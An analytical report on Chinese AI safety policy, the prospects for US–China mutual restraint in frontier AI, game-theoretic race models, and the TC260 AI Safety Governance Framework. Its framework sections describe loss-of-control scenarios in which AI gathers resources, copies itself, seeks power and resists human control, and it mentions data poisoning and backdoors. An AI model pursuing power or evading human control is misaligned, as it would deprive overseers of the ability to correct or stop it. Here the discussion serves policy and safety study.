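# Chinese government AI safety signals and the prospect of mutual restraint with the United States

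## What mutual restraint means and why researchers looked to Beijing in 2025

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which each of two rivals limits or slows its most dangerous AI development on condition that the other does too. The United States and China had no such arrangement in 2025. However, China's government had been issuing documents on AI safety since 2023, and researchers who feared a catastrophe from AI had reason to ask whether these signaled that Beijing would hold back if Washington did. A signal here is a statement or act from which others infer what a government intends.

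Two plans released in late July 2025 made the question hard to avoid. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025; hereafter "the White House plan"), with "Winning the Race" on its cover, on 23 July (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). In it, President Trump's advisers described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a thirteen-point plan for worldwide cooperation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025; hereafter "the Action Plan"), calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". A reader of only the two opening pages would have expected restraint from Beijing sooner than from Washington.

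Existing schedules explain when both plans came out, so neither government need have been responding to the other. Trump had ordered the American plan in January with a 180-day deadline, which ran out on 22 July, and China released its plan at the World AI Conference, which is held every year. The plans do differ in content, but a government can favour cooperation on AI without being willing to build less of it.

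### Four levels of cooperation

Talk of "US–China cooperation on AI safety" often runs together four things that differ greatly in what they would cost each side.

- Sharing safety knowledge: the two sides exchange test methods, research results and known failures. Neither gives up anything it wanted to build, though a test result can help a rival's engineers as well as its safety staff.
- Warning of incidents: each government tells the other when an AI system has caused serious harm or slipped out of control. The price is embarrassment and perhaps some exposed secrets.
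- Banning particular uses: both sides promise to keep AI away from a named purpose, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The underlying systems may still grow as capable as their builders can make them.
- Limiting or slowing frontier development: both sides hold back on building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They might cap the computing power in a training run, or stop at an agreed level of capability until tests catch up.

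Only limits on frontier development fully meet the definition of mutual restraint. Less demanding levels of cooperation may make such limits easier to reach by building contacts and habits, but willingness at one level is weak evidence of willingness at the next. Cold War arms control illustrates the difference. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of an accidental nuclear detonation, which didn't require either to give up any missiles. They agreed to freeze missile launchers in May 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation.

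### Why a rival's conduct matters

The people most interested in the fourth level worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Competition connects this engineering problem to foreign policy. A developer with a year's lead can spend three months on testing and still be first, but a developer with a one-month lead would fall behind its rival. If the developer also believes that coming second would be a disaster, because the winner will dictate terms or be more reckless, cutting the tests can look reasonable even to someone who takes the danger seriously. The rival can reason in the same way, and each side's haste confirms the other's fear. Each side also bears part of the risk from the other's shortcuts, since a system beyond anyone's control may not stay inside the borders of the country that built it.

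This argument assumes that safety work slows development, which is not always true. The White House plan, for example, supports research into interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. A government determined to win therefore has its own reasons to fund some safety research, but much less reason to accept delay.

The argument also depends on what developers believe about their rivals. A company that wrongly expects to be overtaken cuts the same corners as one that is right. This is why even people concerned mainly with American laboratories took an interest in Chinese intentions. Whenever someone proposed that those laboratories slow down, others replied that China would not, so evidence about China directly affected what anyone could ask for in Washington.

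### The American turn of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among many Biden-era measures revoked that day, though some accounts wrongly credit the revocation to an AI order that Trump signed three days later. That later order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In it, Trump also told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

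Vice President JD Vance took this message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He promised to block adversaries' paths to advanced AI and warned other countries that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a friendly commentary, includes a qualification that retellings tend to omit, quoting Vance as saying that this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". Still, China signed the summit's closing declaration and the United States did not, as the Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of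 AI at Paris summit* (2025).

The July plan turned the mood into a programme of lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, tighter export controls on chips, and a diplomatic effort under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It also included safety measures. The plan acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and proposed a programme on interpretability and control under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine whether frontier systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers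 that screen their orders and customers.

These are measures a country takes alone or with its allies. The plan treats China as a competitor to outrun and as a source of suspect models, which the same testing body was to check for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The United States made no offer to which Beijing could respond, and this was a bigger obstacle to mutual restraint than American indifference to danger.

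### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced China's main statement of principle, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, twelve days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. By mid-2025 Trump had revoked that order, but the Chinese initiative remained in place and had offshoots. The document is short, and the four levels are a good way to read it.

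The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on governments to exchange information, share best practices and build a system of tests graded by risk. It contains no arrangement for warning other governments of incidents. The initiative opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs, and calls on major powers to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, but does not propose a ban.

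People hopeful about China can fairly point to the one line relevant to frontier development: research and development bodies should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Taken literally, that is a demanding standard, since nobody knows how to guarantee it for systems much more capable than today's. But the line includes no limit, no test that a developer could fail, and no date.

Other passages point the opposite way. All countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", and China opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which clearly covers American export controls. A cap on frontier systems that preserved the American lead would be hard to reconcile with equal rights to develop AI. These passages suggest that if Beijing ever agreed to limits, it would want concessions on access to technology in return.

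### Whose word binds whom

How much such a text matters depends on who issued it and who has to obey. Seven bodies come up again and again.

| Body | Role in AI | Whom its word binds |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party leadership, headed by Xi Jinping | Sets the overall line | Every Party and state body |
| State Council, the cabinet, headed by Li Qiang | Issues national regulations and policy plans | Ministries and provinces; companies, where it issues regulations |
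| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet, data and AI services | Companies that offer such services in China |
| TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards | Drafts standards and guidance | Nobody, until a regulator or a mandatory standard gives its work force |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Speaks and negotiates abroad | No developer; a treaty would commit the state |
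| Ministry of Commerce | Runs trade talks and China's own export controls | Exporters and investors |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and counter-espionage | People and firms under its security powers; it does not write general AI rules |

*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists the industry ministry and the market regulator alongside the CAC among the agencies that shape China's domestic AI rules.

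A senior leader's statement can be less binding than a lower-ranking agency's rules. Li Qiang is the second most senior figure in the Party, yet the Action Plan he announced consists of sentences beginning "we need to", addressed to all countries, and Chinese companies could ignore it without breaking a rule. The CAC ranks far below him, but when it and other agencies issued measures on generative AI in 2023, companies had to comply or face penalties.

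High-level statements do reach the bodies that write technical standards, though, as the Initiative shows. Xi announced it at a forum on the Belt and Road, his foreign infrastructure programme, and China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Within about two weeks, a CAC official, Gao Lin, proposed it at a TC260 event as a guiding framework for Chinese standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. In September 2024 TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and remedies written in part to implement the Initiative. A list of the technical standards that the Framework would need followed four months later, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The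 standards they report as finished and in effect by October 2025 dealt with labels on AI-generated content, and none concerned loss of control.

So a speech by Xi can fairly quickly become a duty for companies, but only in selected parts. Sheehan and Singer, who work on China at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that Beijing still weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also thought that its growing technical detail might be adding substance to talk that had been mostly symbolic.

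### Anquan

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* causes trouble in nearly all of these documents because it covers both "safety", which suggests accidents, and "security", which suggests enemies. Officials writing in Chinese don't need to choose between the two meanings, but translators do, and English readers can mistake the translator's choice for Chinese policy.

The English text of the 2023 Initiative says countries should work together to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while that of the 2025 Action Plan aims for AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The change from "secure" to "safety" more likely reflects two translators rendering *anquan* differently, in what is otherwise the same formula, than a shift in Beijing's concern from security to safety in under two years. A researcher worried about loss of control would hope to find such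 a shift, and could infer one from the English texts.

The ambiguity goes beyond translation, because Chinese officials treat as one field subjects that Western researchers keep separate. The Framework, which has *anquan* in its title, covers both politically sensitive content and AI that escapes human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, controlling such content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may therefore mean censorship, hackers, a runaway system, or all three, and readers can tell which only from the specific risks named in the passage.

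## When a government's safety statement is evidence that it will hold back

A reader may know which risk a Chinese official means by *anquan* and still not know whether Beijing would slow its developers down to avoid it. For a safety statement to support mutual restraint, it has to provide evidence of what the government wants. Beijing also has to expect enough restraint from Washington to act on that wish, and Chinese restraint has to be likely enough to make American restraint worthwhile. Political scientists developed much of this reasoning to study armies and missiles, and economists and philosophers have since applied it to AI.

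### How confident each side has to be

In this example, two governments each choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain or to race. The payoffs below and the probabilities in the examples that follow are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

| Outcome for one government | Payoff in an assurance game | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
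| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint has an expected payoff of 4*p*. If racing while the rival restrains has a payoff of 3, the expected payoff of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to cooperate but needs assurance that the other will. If racing while the rival restrains has a payoff of 5 instead, the expected payoff of racing is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

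The political scientist Jervis (1978) compared these two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He illustrated the assurance game with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects that the others are about to. Reassurance can keep the hunters cooperating, but it can't do the same in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a player who believes its rival's promise of restraint can safely exploit it. Jervis added that the prospects for cooperation improve if the players expect to face the same choice indefinitely, since cheating today puts future cooperation at risk.

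The payoffs can also change. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited most strongly drives the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. He recalled that American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed their country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. In the assurance game above, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 lowers the required probability that the other side will also restrain itself from 2/3 to 1/2. A United States with a comfortable lead in AI could therefore restrain itself with less confidence that China would do the same than it would need with a narrow lead.

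Fear of catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If racing by either side exposes both to an expected loss of 2 points, the payoff falls to 3 for racing alone, 0 for mutual racing and −2 for restraining alone, but stays at 4 for mutual restraint. Restraint is again the better choice only if the chance that the rival will restrain is above 2/3. Evidence that Chinese leaders take catastrophic risk seriously is therefore useful even when they promise nothing, because it bears on which game they think they are playing. But mutual racing remains stable, because a government that stops alone still faces the risk of a disaster caused by its rival and also loses the race.

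### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known early model of this kind. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works safely. With two teams, maximum enmity, and a range of skill as wide as the range of precautions, the chance of disaster is 1/2 when neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. The chance rises to 2/3 when both teams know both skill levels, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to 0 and about 0.42, respectively.

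In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a game in which states choose whether to pause work on AI far more capable than humans. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of experts. If leaders think losing control would be bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If they think it would matter little compared with the benefits of winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are conditions under which each state will pause only if it trusts the other to, which is the assurance game again. Under other conditions, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such AI until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The paper is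 mainly useful here for showing which assumptions a moratorium depends on, rather than how likely one is.

Others doubt that danger restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players press on however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting so much less valuable. If this is right, a government could believe everything in its own safety documents and still race.

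The model that deals most directly with trust is in *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). It describes two competing firms, but they say it may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low relative to the profit, each firm develops regardless of its rival, but when the risk is high, each would rather stop only if the other does. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone) ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. At levels in between, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, so better evidence about a rival may raise trust considerably without changing what either firm does.

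*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by the same economists, allows firms to pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one equilibrium, called pacing, the leader waits for safety research to catch up while the firm behind keeps racing until it draws level. If states behave the same way, Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap with American ones don't show that Beijing would refuse to slow down once they draw level.

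In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that knowledge of capabilities raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to each other. Openness is therefore more likely to help two governments that can adjust their conduct as they learn.

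### Cheap talk and costly signals

Under all of these models, Washington still needs to estimate Beijing's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) critiques the view that a country should hurry towards artificial general intelligence. It lists four assumptions behind that view, including that some rival is racing too or probably will. A convincing signal of restraint from China would undermine that assumption.

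A government has reason to sound cooperative whatever it intends. Jervis reasoned that a state that wants cooperation should play down what it would gain by exploiting its rival and stress, or even exaggerate, what it would gain from mutual restraint. A state that hopes its rival will slow down alone has good reason to say the same things. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning that an insincere government can make them about as easily as a sincere one.

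A signal is costly if sending it would hurt a government that has no intention of holding back. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by accepting a loss at the outset, as when they mobilize troops. They can also tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer a loss later if they break their word, typically because people at home would punish them. In AI, a government could sink costs by abandoning a large training run it had already funded, and tie its hands with a public pledge that it would be embarrassed to break. Public pledges probably bind Beijing less than they would an elected government, because the Party controls the press and no opposition party can campaign on a broken promise.

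An expensive signal is evidence of restraint only if a government determined to win would be less willing to send it. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A large budget for AI safety research would fail this standard if a government determined to win would also spend the money, as the White House plan suggests it might. Founding an international organisation raises the same problem. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) identifies creating commitments and serving as costly signals as two of the main ways such organisations might influence states, but an organisation that requires nothing difficult of its members does little of either.

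*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, presents a model in which leaders can show their true preferences simply by saying that they intend to cooperate, provided that businesses under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes in response. For example, if a speech by Xi led Chinese investors to withdraw from frontier AI companies, a bluff would have damaged China's own AI industry. An observer would therefore need to check the companies' accounts as well as the text of the speech.

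### How far a signal should move a belief

Suppose an American analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is willing to reciprocate, meaning that it would restrain its developers if it expected Washington to do the same. A willing government has the payoffs of the assurance game, and an unwilling one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The analyst then sees an AI safety statement that 90% of willing governments and 60% of unwilling ones would issue.

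The chance that Beijing is willing and issues the statement is 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.27. The chance that Beijing is unwilling and issues it anyway is 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.42. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance that Beijing is willing, given that it issued the statement, is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. The statement is weak evidence because it raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.39.

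If the government instead took an action that requires a sacrifice, one that 60% of willing governments would take but only 10% of unwilling ones, the two products would be 0.18 and 0.07, and the belief would rise to 0.72. The action is stronger evidence than the statement, even though fewer willing governments would take it, because a willing government is six times as likely as an unwilling one to take the action but only one and a half times as likely to make the statement.

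| What the analyst observes | Belief that Beijing is willing |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| The statement | 0.39 |
| The costly act | 0.72 |
| An opportunity for the costly act, which Beijing lets pass | 0.16 |

The last row covers the case where Beijing had a real opportunity to perform the costly act and didn't take it. This should make the analyst more doubtful, since 90% of unwilling governments would have let the opportunity pass, compared with 40% of willing ones.

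Counting documents can also mislead, because several documents from one policy line are not independent evidence. Once Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, ministries and committees had reason to repeat its language whether or not anyone in Beijing meant to restrain developers. Five statements like the one above would raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.76 if they were independent, which is more than the costly act achieves. If the later ones merely repeat the first, the belief should stay at 0.39. A later document adds evidence only if it contains something that an unwilling government would probably have left out.

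Some scholars of international relations would reject any attempt to infer a government's intentions from its signals. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, which leads even well-meaning states into conflict. Others reply that a well-meaning state can find signals that require enough sacrifice to be believed, but not so much that it dares not send them. Yoder and Haynes noted that there was little empirical work on the question and tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. In the example, assuming the worst means starting from a probability of zero, which no signal can raise. This assumption may be prudent for military planning, but using it to estimate what Beijing will do rules out restraint before considering any evidence.

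### Why the American turn matters

Even if Beijing is willing to hold back, it will do so only if it expects Washington to do the same. Suppose the costly act raises Washington's estimate of Beijing's willingness to 0.72, and there is a 0.5 chance that Beijing expects American restraint. The chance that Beijing holds back is then 0.72 × 0.5, or 0.36. Washington needs that chance to be at least 2/3 in the assurance game, so a signal that would be strong enough if only willingness mattered is now too weak. With willingness at 0.72, the chance that Beijing expects American restraint would have to be about 0.93.

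A chance of 0.5 seems high for the summer of 2025, after Vance's speech in Paris and the White House plan. The Chinese government could reasonably conclude that the United States would not hold back even if China did.

The turn also made Chinese behaviour harder to interpret. If Beijing expected Washington to race, it would race too, whether or not it was willing to accept mutual limits. Rapid Chinese development in 2025 was therefore weak evidence of unwillingness. Cooperative proposals also became less risky to make. An offer of mutual limits is risky if the other side might accept it, but a government confident of a refusal can gain credit for the offer without giving anything up.

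Sometimes a government doesn't consider joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He didn't mention the possibility that neither would. The White House plan similarly leaves out the option of joint restraint.

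### Four tests for a signal

This reasoning gives four tests for any Chinese document, law, organisation or meeting: how much China gives up for it, how specific it is, whether others can check it, and whether it depends on what the other side does.

A safety statement best separates governments willing to hold back from unwilling ones when it places an extra burden on a government that means to race. That burden may have little to do with money or ceremony. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Losing those tanks would have badly hampered a government planning to attack Western Europe.

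A signal also has to be specific enough that someone could break it. The 2023 Initiative's line on human control contains no number comparable to the six divisions. Specific wording also makes misreading less likely, which is a real danger because *anquan* is such a broad term. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation but private ones can trap two sides in conflict. A mistranslation that only one government notices seems closer to the private kind.

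Whether others can check a signal affects how useful it is and how much a government risks by sending it, since a government risks little by breaking a promise in secret. Jervis thought that inspection could ease immediate worries and give warning of danger, though even perfect inspection couldn't guarantee a rival's future intentions. He also saw value in splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side could see whether the other had kept its word before risking more. In *Racing to Ruin*, racing forever becomes self-enforcing when news that a rival has stopped arrives very slowly, because a firm that stops alone cannot count on a timely response. Better detection can also backfire when trust is moderate, since each firm may prefer to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

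The last test is whether the signal shows how Beijing would respond to American conduct. Gorbachev's cuts pass the other three tests well, but they were unilateral, so they showed that he wanted less confrontation without showing what he would do in return for Western cuts. Similarly, a Chinese safety rule that applies whatever the Americans do may show that Beijing takes a danger seriously, and Beijing can adopt it without trusting Washington, but it doesn't show that Beijing would go further if Washington slowed down. An offer to stop at a stated level of capability if American developers did too would bear directly on mutual restraint. But Beijing gives up little by making such an offer when refusal is certain, so the offer has to pass the cost test as well.

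### States are not single actors

The main objection is that "Beijing" has no single, fixed intention for a signal to reveal. China's Foreign Ministry may sincerely want an agreement while the officials who fund computing power do not, and neither speaks for the companies. Preferences also change. Jervis warned that leaders who support the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", because new leaders, values and dangers can appear. Even Kydd, who wrote *International Relations Theory*, a textbook on the game-theoretic approach, calls the assumption that states are rational clearly false as a description, though perhaps close enough in some contexts.

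The objection counts strongly against the phrase "willing government" and any single number attached to it, but less against the comparison behind the number. An analyst can define willingness as the chance that the Chinese system, with all its factions, would slow its developers within the next year if Washington slowed American ones. The analyst can then still ask how much more likely a given act is if the system would do this than if it wouldn't.

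Dropping the assumption that a government is a single actor changes how the tests apply. A concession has to burden people who could otherwise keep the race going, so one from a diplomat counts for less than one from the bodies that control money, chips and licences. Old signals lose value as officials and circumstances change, and the Initiative of October 2023 was nearly two years old when Li Qiang spoke in Shanghai. Arrangements that limit what leaders can do later become more important relative to evidence of what leaders currently want, because a rule backed by an agency may outlast the leader who approved it.

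Analysts can be too trusting as well as too suspicious. Jervis pointed out that British leaders in the 1930s had concluded that the First World War grew partly out of mutual fear, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair terms would satisfy. Even an analyst who understands the security dilemma well can therefore mistake a determined rival for a frightened partner.

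## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official Chinese account of how AI could go wrong is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued in a new version every September since 2024. It lists risks, pairs them with remedies and suggests who should apply them. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September 2026, the first version contained China's first explicit description of a future loss of control over AI. That description takes up very little of the document, which may surprise people who know the Framework only from quotations.

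### How version 1.0 works

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024, lists 26 risks in two groups of thirteen. The first group comes from the technology itself and includes models whose reasoning nobody can trace, training data that attackers have poisoned, and software backdoors. The second group comes from how people use AI and has four categories, which are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. These risks range from phishing emails to AI that tries to "seize control from humans".

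A table at the end matches every risk to technical countermeasures. For example, the drafters warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The table's two remedies are to cut features that people might abuse and to improve tracing of the end use of AI systems. In a separate passage on training data, the drafters recommended leaving out sensitive material on such weapons.

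The framework also proposes ten broader measures, such as traceable labels on AI output, research on explainability, and emergency drills. One measure comes close to regulating frontier AI by calling for registration of systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", and for safety protection from design through maintenance. The framework does not specify the threshold. A developer whose system reached it would have to register and protect the system, but would not have to stop training it.

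The last part consists of guidelines for four kinds of people and organisations, nearly all in the form "should".

| Whom the guidelines address | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of models and algorithms | 10 | Test regularly, write up the results, keep the ability to restore an earlier version |
| Service providers | 10 | Monitor risks in real time, report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities |
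| Users in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure | 9 | Audit systems, be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods |
| General users | 6 | Read the terms of service, avoid entering sensitive information |

The thirteen risks "inherent" in the technology include a non-technical one, that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. Because *anquan* is a broad term, TC260 counts American chip controls as an AI safety risk, in the same list as poisoned data and backdoors. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, treats this as the most notable clause of the 2026 version, but the clause dates from 2024.

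### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them as the main changes. The drafters added a third group, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. The 2024 text of version 1.0 has only two groups and puts both social disruption and loss of control under ethics, although Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes derivative risks as part of that version too.

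The 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework is blunter about labour than the 2024 version, which referred vaguely to changing views on employment, fertility and education. The 2025 version, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, says that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and expects a significant fall in demand for traditional workers.

SESEC lists the five grades of risk as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor assigns a grade based on the AI's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. This method suits a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool better than a laboratory training a frontier model. Before release, a model has no users and no sector, so the assessor would learn little from two of the three factors, however capable the model was.

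Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The subject was awkward because the government had generally supported such models and Chinese developers were releasing many of them. The drafters warned that flaws in a base model could spread to whatever others build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". They proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Such assessment addresses inherited defects but would not stop a criminal from deliberately altering a sound model.

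Version 2.0 changed less on weapons than it appears to. The drafters added a warning that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through AI systems that retrieve outside documents while composing an answer. Sheehan and Singer also report a countermeasure in version 2.0, keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, but TC260 had already recommended this in nearly the same words in 2024. The Chinese list includes missiles instead of the radiological weapons in the category American analysts usually call CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

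Version 2.0 also organizes its guidelines by stage of a system's life, from research to everyday use, instead of listing them separately for developers, providers and users. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps. The change also makes it a little harder to tell who would be held responsible for a failure.

### Loss of control, from description to duty

Version 1.0 covers loss of control in one sentence, the last item under ethical risks. In TC260's English text, "there is a risk" of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from people. The Chinese text seems more guarded, since Reuters translates the phrase as "could not be ruled out".

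The table of countermeasures lists only one remedy for the risk of an AI system gathering power for itself: AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. The matching duty falls on users in those sectors, such as electricity companies, who should ensure that AI products "remain subject to human control". None of the ten guidelines for developers mentions this scenario. The nearest one is to develop reliable alignment algorithms, which are methods for making a system's behaviour match human values.

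Version 2.0 describes the danger more specifically and, according to The Straits Times, says that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it begins to gather resources and power. This is more worrying because warning signs might come too late. Version 2.0 also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and an appendix whose first item calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final say. Sheehan and Singer report that it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker suits this danger better than an electricity company's emergency plan does, but it works only if the system cannot stop people from using it.

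The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is nearly as ambiguous as *anquan*. Version 3.0, from 2026, uses it both for misbehaving agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and for a single machine that malfunctions in an automated warehouse. In the English text of version 1.0, "loss of control" describes AI failures in fields such as transport and finance after misuse or an attack. Version 2.0 uses "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons to mean the spread of that knowledge. Version 3.0 introduces the possibility of AI escaping human control altogether with a different phrase, 脱离人类控制, or "breaking away from human control". Counting how often "loss of control" appears will therefore overestimate how much the framework discusses that possibility.

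### Who wrote it and how far it binds

The CAC, China's internet regulator, guided the work. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to a CAC announcement translated by Geopolitechs. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Companies thus helped to write the first draft of any later rules they would have to obey, which makes those rules more likely to be workable and less likely to hurt the companies.

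None of the framework is law. The CAC described version 2.0 as a technical document of TC260, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV that the local news site 杭州网 republished, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that version 3.0 isn't mandatory, but that regulators can measure a company against it. A company that ignored it might therefore still face awkward questions.

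Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without legislating. After its rules on generative AI, the regulator was in no hurry to write further binding law. If this is right, the Framework's growth reflects caution about regulation as well as concern about risk.

How strong the Framework is as evidence also depends on its intended audience. Officials may tell foreigners what they want to hear, but they have less reason to mislead their own bureaucracy. Sheehan and Singer noted that versions 1.0 and 2.0 both came with an official English translation, but judged version 2.0 to be mainly for domestic readers. The CAC had launched it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards.

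### The route into standards

TC260 also writes standards, so it can give its guidance more force. Chinese national standards carry the prefix GB if mandatory, GB/T if recommended and GB/Z if they only offer guidance. Sheehan and Singer expected China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading AI risks.

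In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released *网络安全标准实践指南*, a draft practice guide on the secure use of AI applications. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two state-owned banks. OhmyNews mentions a document on identities for AI agents, GB/Z 185-2026. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. The article quotes Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, who said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

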